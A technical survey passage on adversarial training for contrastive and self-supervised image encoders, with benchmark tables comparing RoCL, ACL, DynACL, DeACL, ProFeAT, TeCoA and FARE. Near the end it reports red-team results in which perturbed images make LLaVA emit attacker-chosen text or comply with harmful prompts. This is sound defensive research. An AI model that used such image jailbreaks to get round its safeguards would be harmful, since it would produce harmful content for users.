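RoCL is less robust than supervised adversarial training under AutoAttack, although Kim and colleagues described its robustness as comparable to that of supervised methods such as TRADES. When Fan and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe, its accuracy was 39.54% under PGD-20 but only 28.38% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The accuracy of a supervised adversarially trained encoder fell only from 44.40% to 42.22%, so the gap between the two grew from about 5 points to about 14.

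Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, introduced ACL and tried three ways of pairing the views. They attacked one view, attacked both, or trained on a clean pair and an attacked pair at the same time. Training on both pairs worked best:

$$\ell_{\text{ACL}}=\ell(x,x^+)+\ell(x+\delta,\,x^++\delta^+),$$

with the other images left out of the notation. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, set out the attacks of several such methods side by side. RoCL and ACL use nearly the same attack and differ mainly in which views they perturb.

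ACL's more important change is to keep separate batch normalisation parameters for clean and attacked images, while sharing all the other weights. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread, which are very different for clean and attacked images. Using a single set of parameters for both harmed training. Users normally keep the set for attacked images after pretraining.

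Jiang and colleagues mainly tested ACL as a starting point for supervised training with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 79.90% to 82.19% and its accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 52.82%. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, the gain under PGD was smaller, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

### AdvCL-2021 attacks the whole image

Fan and colleagues developed AdvCL to train an encoder that would be robust with only a standard linear probe. It is called AdvCL-2021 here because an unrelated 2026 method for language models has the same name.

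RoCL and ACL attack cropped and recoloured views, but a real attacker perturbs the full image. AdvCL-2021 leaves the two augmented views clean and adds an attacked copy of the original image as a third view. A fourth view contains only the image's fine detail, which Fan and colleagues extract with a Fourier transform.

AdvCL-2021 also creates pseudo-labels. A separate encoder, pretrained without labels on ImageNet, converts every training image into features, and k-means sorts these into clusters. Each image's cluster number is its pseudo-label, which the new encoder learns to predict under attack while it trains on the contrastive loss. This should help because InfoNCE separates individual images, whereas the later classifier has to separate classes. Fan and colleagues use five clusterings at once, each with between 2 and 500 clusters.

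Most of the gain came from attacking the original full image instead of the augmented views. With a standard linear probe, this change raised PGD-20 accuracy from 43.51% to 50.19%. The fine-detail view added only 0.26 points. Removing the pseudo-labels lowered PGD accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89% and clean accuracy from 80.85% to 77.73%.

These ablations used PGD, which also overstates this method's robustness. The complete AdvCL-2021 had 42.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, where its lead over ACL was 3.4 points, compared with 7.6 under PGD-20.

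Results also differ on how much AdvCL-2021 benefits from ImageNet. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 worked nearly as well, with 50.10% accuracy under PGD. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, made the same substitution and got 37.46% under AutoAttack, five points below the ImageNet version and no better than ACL. Overfitting might explain part of the difference, since Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, found that AdvCL-2021 overfitted severely over 1,000 passes through the data and did better with 400.

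### Asymmetric InfoNCE

In the cat and dog example, the attack left the attacked cat's features closer to the dog's than to the clean cat's. Ordinary adversarial contrastive learning pulls the clean and attacked cats together, which moves the clean cat towards the dog. At the same time, the loss pushes the clean cat and the dog apart. Yu and colleagues call this conflict identity confusion.

Their first remedy makes the attacked view do most of the moving. Let $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,b)$ be a similarity whose gradient moves only $a$. For clean features $z$ and attacked features $z^{\text{adv}}$, the new similarity is

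$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z,z^{\text{adv}})=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z,z^{\text{adv}})+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z^{\text{adv}},z).$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the pull on the clean view has a quarter of the weight of the pull on the attacked view. During training, $\alpha$ rises towards 0.5, where the two weights are equal, as attacks become less able to move the features. With $\alpha=1$, only clean views moved and the features of all images collapsed to a single point, which supports the idea that attacked views can drag clean ones in the wrong direction.

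Yu and colleagues also give more weight to pushing apart views of different images that have similar features, such as the attacked cat and the dog. This could also push apart two images of cats, so they correct for the expected share of such false negatives.

With both changes and a standard linear probe, RoCL's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.98% to 42.96%, and AdvCL-2021's rose from 51.00% to 52.65%. Clean accuracy rose by about two points for both. In Fan and colleagues' tests, PGD had overstated the robustness of both original methods by eight to eleven points, so AdvCL-2021's gain of 1.65 points under PGD is weak evidence of greater robustness.

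The time savings are clearer. A simple model with two clean views and an attacked original image reached 51.31% with the new loss at 101 seconds per pass, while AdvCL-2021 reached 51.00% at 182 seconds. The simple model reached 50.27% even with ordinary InfoNCE, so AdvCL-2021's fine-detail view and pseudo-labels contributed little here as well.

### Strong augmentation helps features but harms robustness

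Contrastive learning relies on much stronger augmentation than supervised adversarial training, which only shifts and flips images. A contrastive view may be a crop covering a tenth of the original image, enlarged, recoloured and sometimes converted to greyscale. Luo and colleagues argue that this stronger augmentation is the main reason contrastive encoders had been less robust than supervised ones.

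Strong augmentation is useful because it makes views of different images of the same class overlap. Two photographs of cats may share very little, but a close crop of fur from one can look like a close crop from the other. Training also pulls each crop's features toward those of other views of the same photograph, so the features of the two photographs move closer together without a label. Weak augmentation creates few of these overlaps and produces poor features.

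The same distortions make the training images unlike the test images. Luo and colleagues measured the distance between augmented training images and unaltered test images with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The distance was six times as large for contrastive augmentation as for the augmentation used in supervised adversarial training. An encoder may therefore learn to resist small changes to augmented images without becoming as robust to small changes to unaltered ones.

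Classes can also overlap. If two images from different classes differ by no more than 16/255 in every colour value, the image halfway between them is within 8/255 of both, so no classifier can be right about every allowed perturbation of both images. CIFAR-10 images from different classes are farther apart than this under supervised augmentation, but the smallest distance falls almost to zero under contrastive augmentation. One cause is that close crops from two photographs can both be completely black or both completely white.

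Luo and colleagues measured overlap by the minimum distance between classes. They augmented each of the 50,000 training images 50 times, and a single pair of blank crops from different classes is enough to bring that minimum close to zero. This measurement shows that classes can overlap, but not how often they do. Weakening the augmentation reduces both the overlap and the distribution gap, so it is hard to tell which does more harm.

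### DynACL reduces the augmentation over time

No fixed augmentation strength closed the gap with supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues scaled the strength from $s=0$, which only flips images, to $s=1$, which applies the full set of contrastive augmentations. ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.62% at $s=1$ and 41.79% at $s=0.5$, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training.

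Their method, DynACL, starts with strong augmentation to learn useful features and weakens it in steps. At pass $t$ of $T$, the strength is

$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $K$ is the number of passes between steps. With $T=1000$ and $K=50$, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. At pass 480, nine steps have taken place, so $s=1-9\times0.05=0.55$.

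DynACL also shifts weight in the loss from clean pairs to attacked pairs. The clean loss has weight $1-w$ and the adversarial loss has weight $1+w$, where $w=\tfrac23(1-s)$. At pass 480, $w$ is 0.30. The following values come from applying the published settings at three points in training.

| Pass | Strength $s$ | Smallest crop, share of image | Chance of colour distortion | Chance of turning grey | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
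|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 480 | 0.55 | 50.5% | 44% | 11% | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

A short post-processing stage turns DynACL into DynACL++. It addresses the mismatch that AdvCL-2021 also tried to fix, between telling images apart and telling classes apart, but needs no outside encoder:

1. The encoder computes features with its clean normalisation parameters, and k-means clustering of these features gives each training image a pseudo-label.
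2. A linear classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels from clean images. The encoder stays frozen and uses its adversarial normalisation parameters.
3. The encoder and classifier then train together on the pseudo-labels with TRADES.

This takes around 25 passes, compared with about 1,000 for pretraining. Training the classifier first gives the encoder a sensible target before its weights start to change.

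On CIFAR-10, the new schedule raised AutoAttack accuracy from ACL's 37.62% to 45.04%, and adding post-processing (DynACL++) raised it to 46.46%. The schedule adds less when post-processing is also used, about three points, because ACL with post-processing alone reached 43.24%. Keeping the two loss weights equal throughout training lowered DynACL++ to 44.81%, so part of that three-point gain comes from the weights rather than the augmentation. DynACL also uses two training techniques from later contrastive methods, though Luo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the schedule.

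DynACL seems to avoid robust overfitting. Supervised adversarial training eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy on test images, but DynACL was still improving after 2,000 passes over the training data.

### DynACL++ matches a basic supervised baseline

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. All robust figures in the table are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pretraining | Clean, standard probe (%) | Robust, standard probe (%) | Robust, adversarial probe (%) | Robust, full fine-tuning (%) |
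|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 77.90 | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL-2021, clusters from CIFAR-10 | 73.23 | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 |
| AdvCL-2021, clusters from ImageNet | 80.85 | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 |
| DynACL | 77.41 | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |

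With a standard linear probe, DynACL++ beat supervised adversarial training by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. A different random seed could easily reverse such a small difference. DynACL++ was also 4.5 points less accurate on clean images.

This result matches a basic supervised baseline but falls short of the best supervised models. On RobustBench, a supervised ResNet-18 with stronger augmentation exceeds 52%, and larger networks do far better.

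Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to beat its supervised counterpart. AdvCL-2021 had already done so in Fan and colleagues' table, by 42.57% to 42.22%, but their supervised baseline was four points weaker than Luo and colleagues', and AdvCL-2021 also used ImageNet.

Results on other datasets depended on how many labels were available. On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ reached 20.05% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.27% for supervised adversarial training. On STL-10, which has far more unlabelled images than labelled ones, DynACL++ reached 47.21%, compared with 29.21% for supervised training.

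Full fine-tuning hides most of the differences between pretraining methods. Their scores ranged over 20 points with a standard probe but less than six after full fine-tuning. RoCL, the weakest method with a frozen encoder, came within four points of supervised training when fully fine-tuned.

The methods above all fix PGD's settings by hand during pretraining. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) instead learns an attack strategy that adapts to each image and to the encoder's progress. It reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 and resistance to robust overfitting, and its strategy can be added to other methods. Another approach distils the features of a standard encoder into a robust one, but *ProFeAT* found that, on larger models, this still left a large gap to supervised adversarial training.

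### Adding pseudo-labelled images to supervised training

An earlier way to use unlabelled images needs some labels to begin with. In semi-supervised adversarial training, a model first learns from the labelled set $S_l$ and then assigns a pseudo-label $\hat y$ to every image in an unlabelled set $S_u$. A new model trains adversarially on both, with a weight $\gamma$ to balance them:

$$\frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_l}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\frac{1-\gamma}{|S_u|}\sum_{x\in S_u}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y).$$

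Carmon and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2019, using 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Later researchers replaced the collected images with synthetic ones. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* that one such model reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images. Their method selects extra images mostly from near the boundaries between classes. It achieved nearly the same robustness with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data and cut total training time to between a third and a quarter of the original.

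This approach has produced much more robust CIFAR-10 models than contrastive pretraining when labels are plentiful. When there are very few labels, the first model is too inaccurate to provide good pseudo-labels, but contrastive pretraining can improve it. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a network with ACL on all the CIFAR-10 images, trained it on the labelled ones, used it to label the rest, and then did adversarial training on everything. With labels for 1% of the images (500 in total), this reached 75.66% clean accuracy and 50.67% accuracy under PGD, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% for UAT++, a semi-supervised method without the pretraining. With 10% of the labels, the two methods had almost equal accuracy under PGD, at 51.09% and 50.43%.

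DynACL++ reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1% of the labels and 48.56% with 10%. The 1% result is close to what supervised adversarial training achieves with all the labels, so the case for contrastive pretraining is strongest when labels are scarce.

### Pretraining takes many hours even on small images

ACL pretrains for 1,000 passes over the training data, with a five-step attack before every update. Luo and colleagues timed four methods on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, using a ResNet-18 and 32×32-pixel images. ACL took 32.7 hours, DynACL 29.4, DynACL++ 30.3 and AdvCL-2021 105.0.

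Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, combined two ways to reduce the computation needed for training. They took 16 crops from each image instead of two, so the encoder needed far fewer passes. They also used "free" adversarial training, in which one gradient calculation updates both the perturbation and the weights.

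The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with an adversarial linear probe. The method with 16 crops matches the views of an image but, unlike SimCLR, does not push other images away.

| Pretraining | Attack in training | Minutes | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2 crops | five-step PGD | 934 | 72.86 | 12.57 |
| SimCLR, 2 crops | free | 157 | 69.97 | 27.51 |
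| 16 crops | five-step PGD | 530 | 76.55 | 26.57 |
| 16 crops | free | 97 | 71.89 | 30.14 |

The combination was almost ten times as fast as adversarial SimCLR, and free training accounted for most of the speedup. But this SimCLR baseline was very weak. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, ACL and DynACL++ reached 40.91% and 47.95% with the same kind of probe, so the faster method is much less robust than either.

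Some of the AutoAttack results also look wrong. The 16-crop encoder trained with five-step PGD scored 23.93% at a budget of 4/255 and 26.57% at 8/255, although the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

Larger images remain difficult. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Ghofrani and Jamshidi's best encoder had 46.26% accuracy on clean images and 13.94% under PGD at 8/255.

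### What theory guarantees about the later task

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove a link between a low contrastive loss under attack and robustness on the later task. In the simplest case, with one other image per comparison,

$$R_{\text{task}}\le\frac{R_{\text{con}}-q\,\ell(0)}{1-q}+\text{sampling error}.$$

$R_{\text{con}}$ is the average contrastive loss under attack. $R_{\text{task}}$ is the best linear classifier's loss under attack, averaged over two-class tasks. $q$ is the chance that two random images share a class. $\ell(0)$ is the loss when the encoder's output does not distinguish the matching image from the other one, and it equals 1 for the loss functions that Zou and Liu consider.

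For ten equally common classes, $q$ is 0.1. If $R_{\text{con}}$ is 0.4 and the sampling error is negligible, the bound on $R_{\text{task}}$ is $(0.4-0.1)/0.9\approx0.33$. Each misclassified image contributes a loss of at least 1, so the classifier can be wrong under attack on at most a third of images, averaged over all pairs of classes. If $R_{\text{con}}$ is 0.7, the limit rises to two thirds, which is above the error rate of one half from guessing between two classes.

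The proof assumes that matching views are independent images from the same class, such as photographs of two different cats. In practice, contrastive learning uses two views of one photograph, because finding a second cat would require a label. The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks, so results for a particular pair of classes could be much worse.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, use the similarity between clean and attacked features to bound how much an attack can raise a classifier's loss. A low adversarial contrastive loss means that these features stay similar. If both have length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\,\mathrm{sim}}$, where $\mathrm{sim}$ is their cosine similarity. If the classifier's loss can change by at most $C$ per unit of distance,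 an attack can raise it by at most $C$ times that distance.

Even with a similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.45, and with $C=5$ the loss could rise by 2.24. That would reduce the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.10. To guarantee that this probability stayed above 0.5, the similarity would have to be above 0.99.

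## Making a pretrained encoder robust without labels

Contrastive adversarial pretraining builds a robust encoder from random weights, which takes many hours even on small images. A faster approach starts from an ordinary encoder, often a public one, and trains a copy whose features stay close to the original's even under attack. The original's features serve as the training target in place of labels.

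Let $f$ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $f_R$ the robust copy. For an image $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, a general form of the loss is

$$d\big(f_R(x),f(x)\big)+\gamma\,d\big(f_R(x+\delta),f_R(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between feature vectors, such as one minus their cosine similarity, and $\gamma$ is a weight.

The first term preserves what the original encoder has learned by keeping the copy's features for each clean image close to the original's. The second makes the copy robust by penalising it when an attack moves its features far. Both terms are needed, because an exact copy of $f$ reduces the first to zero but is as fragile as $f$, while an encoder that gives every image the same features reduces the second to zero but is useless.

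If both terms are small, the copy's features on an attacked image are close to the original's features on the clean one. With Euclidean distance, for example, if the two encoders differ by 0.1 on the clean image and the attack moves the copy's features by 0.2, the difference is at most 0.3. A classifier built on the original features will still be correct if it can tolerate a shift of that size.

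Kowalczuk and colleagues used this loss with $\gamma=2$ to fine-tune pretrained encoders. They chose it because it does not depend on a particular downstream task and needs far less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

### DeACL learns the features first and makes them robust afterwards

The loss comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, who call their method DeACL. It has two stages:

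1. SimCLR trains an ordinary encoder for 1,000 passes, with strong augmentation and no attacks.
2. This encoder becomes a frozen teacher. For each image, a five-step PGD attack pushes the student's features away from the teacher's clean features, and the student then trains on the loss above.

Separating the stages allows each to use settings that suit it. Only the teacher trains with strong augmentation, which helps contrastive learning but harms robustness. When Zhang and colleagues also applied strong augmentation to the student's attacked images, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.31% to 7.62%. Adding a contrastive term to the second stage instead reduced accuracy from 45.31% to 34.18%. The student's features don't collapse to a single point without that term, because the teacher gives different images different targets.

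With a ResNet-18 and a standard linear probe, DeACL had 80.17% clean accuracy and 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result was about the same as DynACL's and slightly below DynACL++'s. DeACL's 53.95% accuracy under PGD-20 greatly overstates its robustness. Its AutoAttack accuracy also depended on the teacher, ranging from 41.31% with Barlow Twins to 46.29% with the contrastive method MoCoV2.

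If self-supervised learning needs 10 times as many passes as supervised learning, and attacks make each pass take seven times as much computation, then using attacks throughout self-supervised learning takes 70 times as much computation as ordinary supervised training. Doing self-supervised learning first and training against attacks afterward takes about 17 times as much.

*ProFeAT*, a 2024 paper that builds on DeACL, compares the methods by roughly how many times each training image passes through a network, including attack steps. ACL and DynACL need 12,000 passes, AdvCL-2021 13,000, DeACL 1,700 and supervised TRADES 1,210. Training the teacher takes 1,000 of DeACL's passes, so starting from a public encoder would leave 700. Zhang and colleagues reported GPU times of 0.45 days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL-2021.

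### An ordinary teacher is an imperfect target

A teacher trained without attacks may rely on patterns that a robust student cannot use. For example, it might recognise leopards partly by a faint texture that changes each pixel value by only 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase or reverse this texture. A robust student must therefore ignore the texture, but matching the teacher's features requires using it, so the two terms of the loss conflict.

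The teacher's training task is a second source of mismatch, because SimCLR trains a model to distinguish individual images rather than classes. *ProFeAT* argues that the features most useful for classification may be only weakly represented in the teacher's output, and that training the student to match the whole output suppresses them further.

Experiments with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 support both explanations. Robust accuracy is measured with GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in less time. A SimCLR teacher with 70.85% clean accuracy and no robustness produced a student with 50.71% clean and 24.63% robust accuracy. A supervised TRADES teacher had only 59.88% clean accuracy, but its student reached 54.86% clean and 27.17% robust accuracy.

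That comparison changes two things at once, because the TRADES teacher was both robust and trained with labels. Another test, without attacks, isolates the effect of the training task. The SimCLR teacher scored 70.85% and its student 64.90%, while an ordinary supervised teacher scored 69.96% and its student 71.73%. The contrastive task therefore accounts for some of the mismatch, independently of robustness.

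### The projection head recovers clean accuracy

ProFeAT (projected feature adversarial training) keeps SimCLR's projection head and places a frozen copy on top of both the teacher and the student. The head can map different features to similar outputs, so the student can match the teacher's outputs even when their features differ.

Let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the features of teacher and student, and $p$ the shared head. ProFeAT averages two losses:

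$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{feat}}&=-\cos\big(T(x),S(x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(S(x),S(x+\delta)\big),\\
L_{\text{proj}}&=-\cos\big(pT(x),pS(x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(pS(x),pS(x+\delta)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Each has the same two parts as DeACL's loss, with the robustness part weighted by $\beta=8$. Another version, which matched the teacher only after the head and enforced robustness only on the features below it, failed. With a low $\beta$ the student had less than 1% robust accuracy, and with a high one its features collapsed.

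ProFeAT also changes DeACL's training attack and data augmentation. The attack perturbs images to disrupt both the student's match with the teacher after the head and the stability of the student's own features. The student is trained on images strongly altered by AutoAugment, while the teacher receives only padded and cropped ones. The table shows the effect of these changes on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10.

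| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| DeACL with the projection head | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| ProFeAT without the projection head | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Full ProFeAT | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The head raised clean accuracy by about five points in both comparisons but hardly changed robust accuracy. Most of the gain in robustness came from the augmentation, which by itself raised DeACL's GAMA accuracy to 27.13%.

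Earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a projection head to a ResNet-18 lowered its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.31% to 42.48%. The source of the head may explain part of the disagreement with *ProFeAT*. In *ProFeAT*, putting the pretrained, frozen head on the student but not on the teacher reduced clean accuracy to 40.43%. Network size may also matter, because ProFeAT outperformed DeACL by a much wider margin with larger networks.

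The next table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, both in per cent and measured with a standard linear probe. The DeACL and ProFeAT students learned from the same teachers.

| Network and dataset | Supervised TRADES | DeACL | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.74 / 47.60 | 80.05 / 48.15 | 81.68 / 47.02 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.07 / 23.14 | 51.53 / 21.91 | 53.47 / 22.61 |
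| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.50 / 51.59 | 83.83 / 48.85 | 87.62 / 51.95 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.87 / 25.72 | 52.92 / 23.82 | 61.08 / 26.81 |

On the larger network, ProFeAT scored higher than TRADES on both datasets. Its 0.36-point lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of an advantage, because RobustBench lists a TRADES model with the same architecture at 53.08%. On CIFAR-100, ProFeAT led by about one point in both clean and robust accuracy. It requires 1,800 passes, only slightly more than DeACL.

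More accurate teachers produced more robust students. When the SimCLR teacher trained for 100 passes instead of 1,000, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.85% to 55.73%, and the student's robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 20.86%. This is a reason to start from the most accurate encoder available.

### TeCoA makes CLIP robust with class labels

CLIP is a natural candidate. Its image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ were trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its matching text similar features. To classify an image, a user writes a short text $t_k$ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose text features are most similar to the image's features. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples from the new classes.

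CLIP has no more built-in resistance to attack than other undefended encoders. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked its ViT-L/14 version, a large vision transformer, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to zero at a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

Mao and colleagues introduced a remedy called TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet with class labels. The text encoder stays frozen. For an image with class $y$, the loss is

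$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the class texts as the classifier. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with it. The sum covers only ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vector, so training can change that length arbitrarily. The length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but larger models that take CLIP's features as input use it.

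### FARE keeps the original features and needs no text

Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. It needs neither labels nor the text encoder:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original image encoder. FARE combines the two terms of the general loss into one by comparing the new encoder's features for attacked images with the original encoder's features for clean images. Because the perturbation can be zero, a small loss also means that the features of clean images have barely changed. Unlike cosine similarity, the squared distance also penalizes changes in the features' length.

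Zhang and colleagues tried similar direct matching in DeACL and found it worse than two separate terms. In *ProFeAT*, replacing the robustness terms with direct matching raised clean accuracy from 61.05% to 65.34% but cut robust accuracy from 27.41% to 22.40%. That trade-off may suit CLIP better because other systems depend on its clean features staying the same.

A theorem shows why keeping the features close preserves zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

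$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2.$$

Cosine similarity compares vectors after scaling them to length 1, so the proof first shows that its change cannot exceed the distance between the two scaled image vectors. It then splits that distance into one part from the change in the features and another from the change in their length. Each part is at most the unscaled distance divided by the length of either image vector, which gives the factor of 2.

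Suppose an image's original features have length 10, and its similarity is 0.28 to the correct text and 0.24 to the runner-up. The decision stays correct if both similarities change by less than 0.02. The theorem guarantees this if the features move by less than 0.1, or 1% of their length.

The theorem compares the two encoders on the same clean image, but its proof works for any two image vectors, including $\phi(x+\delta)$ and $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$, whose distance FARE minimises. This explains why a low FARE loss should help with any set of class texts, including classes absent from the training data. However, a low loss does not certify any image in practice, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the features furthest.

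### FARE mainly preserves more clean accuracy than TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned encoders with both methods for two passes over ImageNet, using a ten-step PGD attack. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then attacked the encoders with two of AutoAttack's components. The table's figures are percentages, and its last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

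| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on. On the other datasets, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy at each training budget. Robust accuracy was similar unless the attack exceeded the training budget. Under attacks of 4/255, the encoders trained at 2/255 scored 27.0% with TeCoA and 20.5% with FARE.

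Most of FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

Many vision-language models consist of a frozen CLIP image encoder connected to a language model. Since FARE preserves the encoder's features, users can swap in the robust version without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, which describe images and answer questions about them.

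The scores below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Captioning scores measure agreement with human descriptions and can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder and training budget | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
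| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

FARE's advantage in clean performance was larger here than in zero-shot classification, at nearly ten points for LLaVA. This is consistent with the concern about feature length, though the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of other distortions. LLaVA also reported objects that were not in the image less often with FARE than with TeCoA, but more often than with the original encoder.

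Images made to fool OpenFlamingo also reduced LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5 when both models used the original CLIP. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, these images had no visible effect on its score.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. With 10,000 attack steps per image, they succeeded on all 150 images against the original encoder, even at a budget of 2/255. Against either encoder trained at 4/255, they never succeeded at budgets up to 4/255. With zero successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

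Another test used an attacked image to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful prompts. Without an attack, LLaVA produced harmful answers to 12 prompts with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. The attack raised these counts to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. A robust image encoder also doesn't stop attacks through the text.

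### Captions as a guide for the attack

FARE's attack moves an image's features as far as it can, in any direction. A real attacker usually wants to change how the image matches text, so training against attacks on that match might prepare the encoder better. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, argue that class labels are too narrow for this purpose, since "a photo of a dog" leaves out the dog's colour and the grass and ball in the picture.

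Their method, QT-AFT, asks a vision-language model to describe every ImageNet image in about 50 words. It then adds a contrastive loss to FARE's:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\Big[\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{text}}(x+\delta,t)\Big].$$

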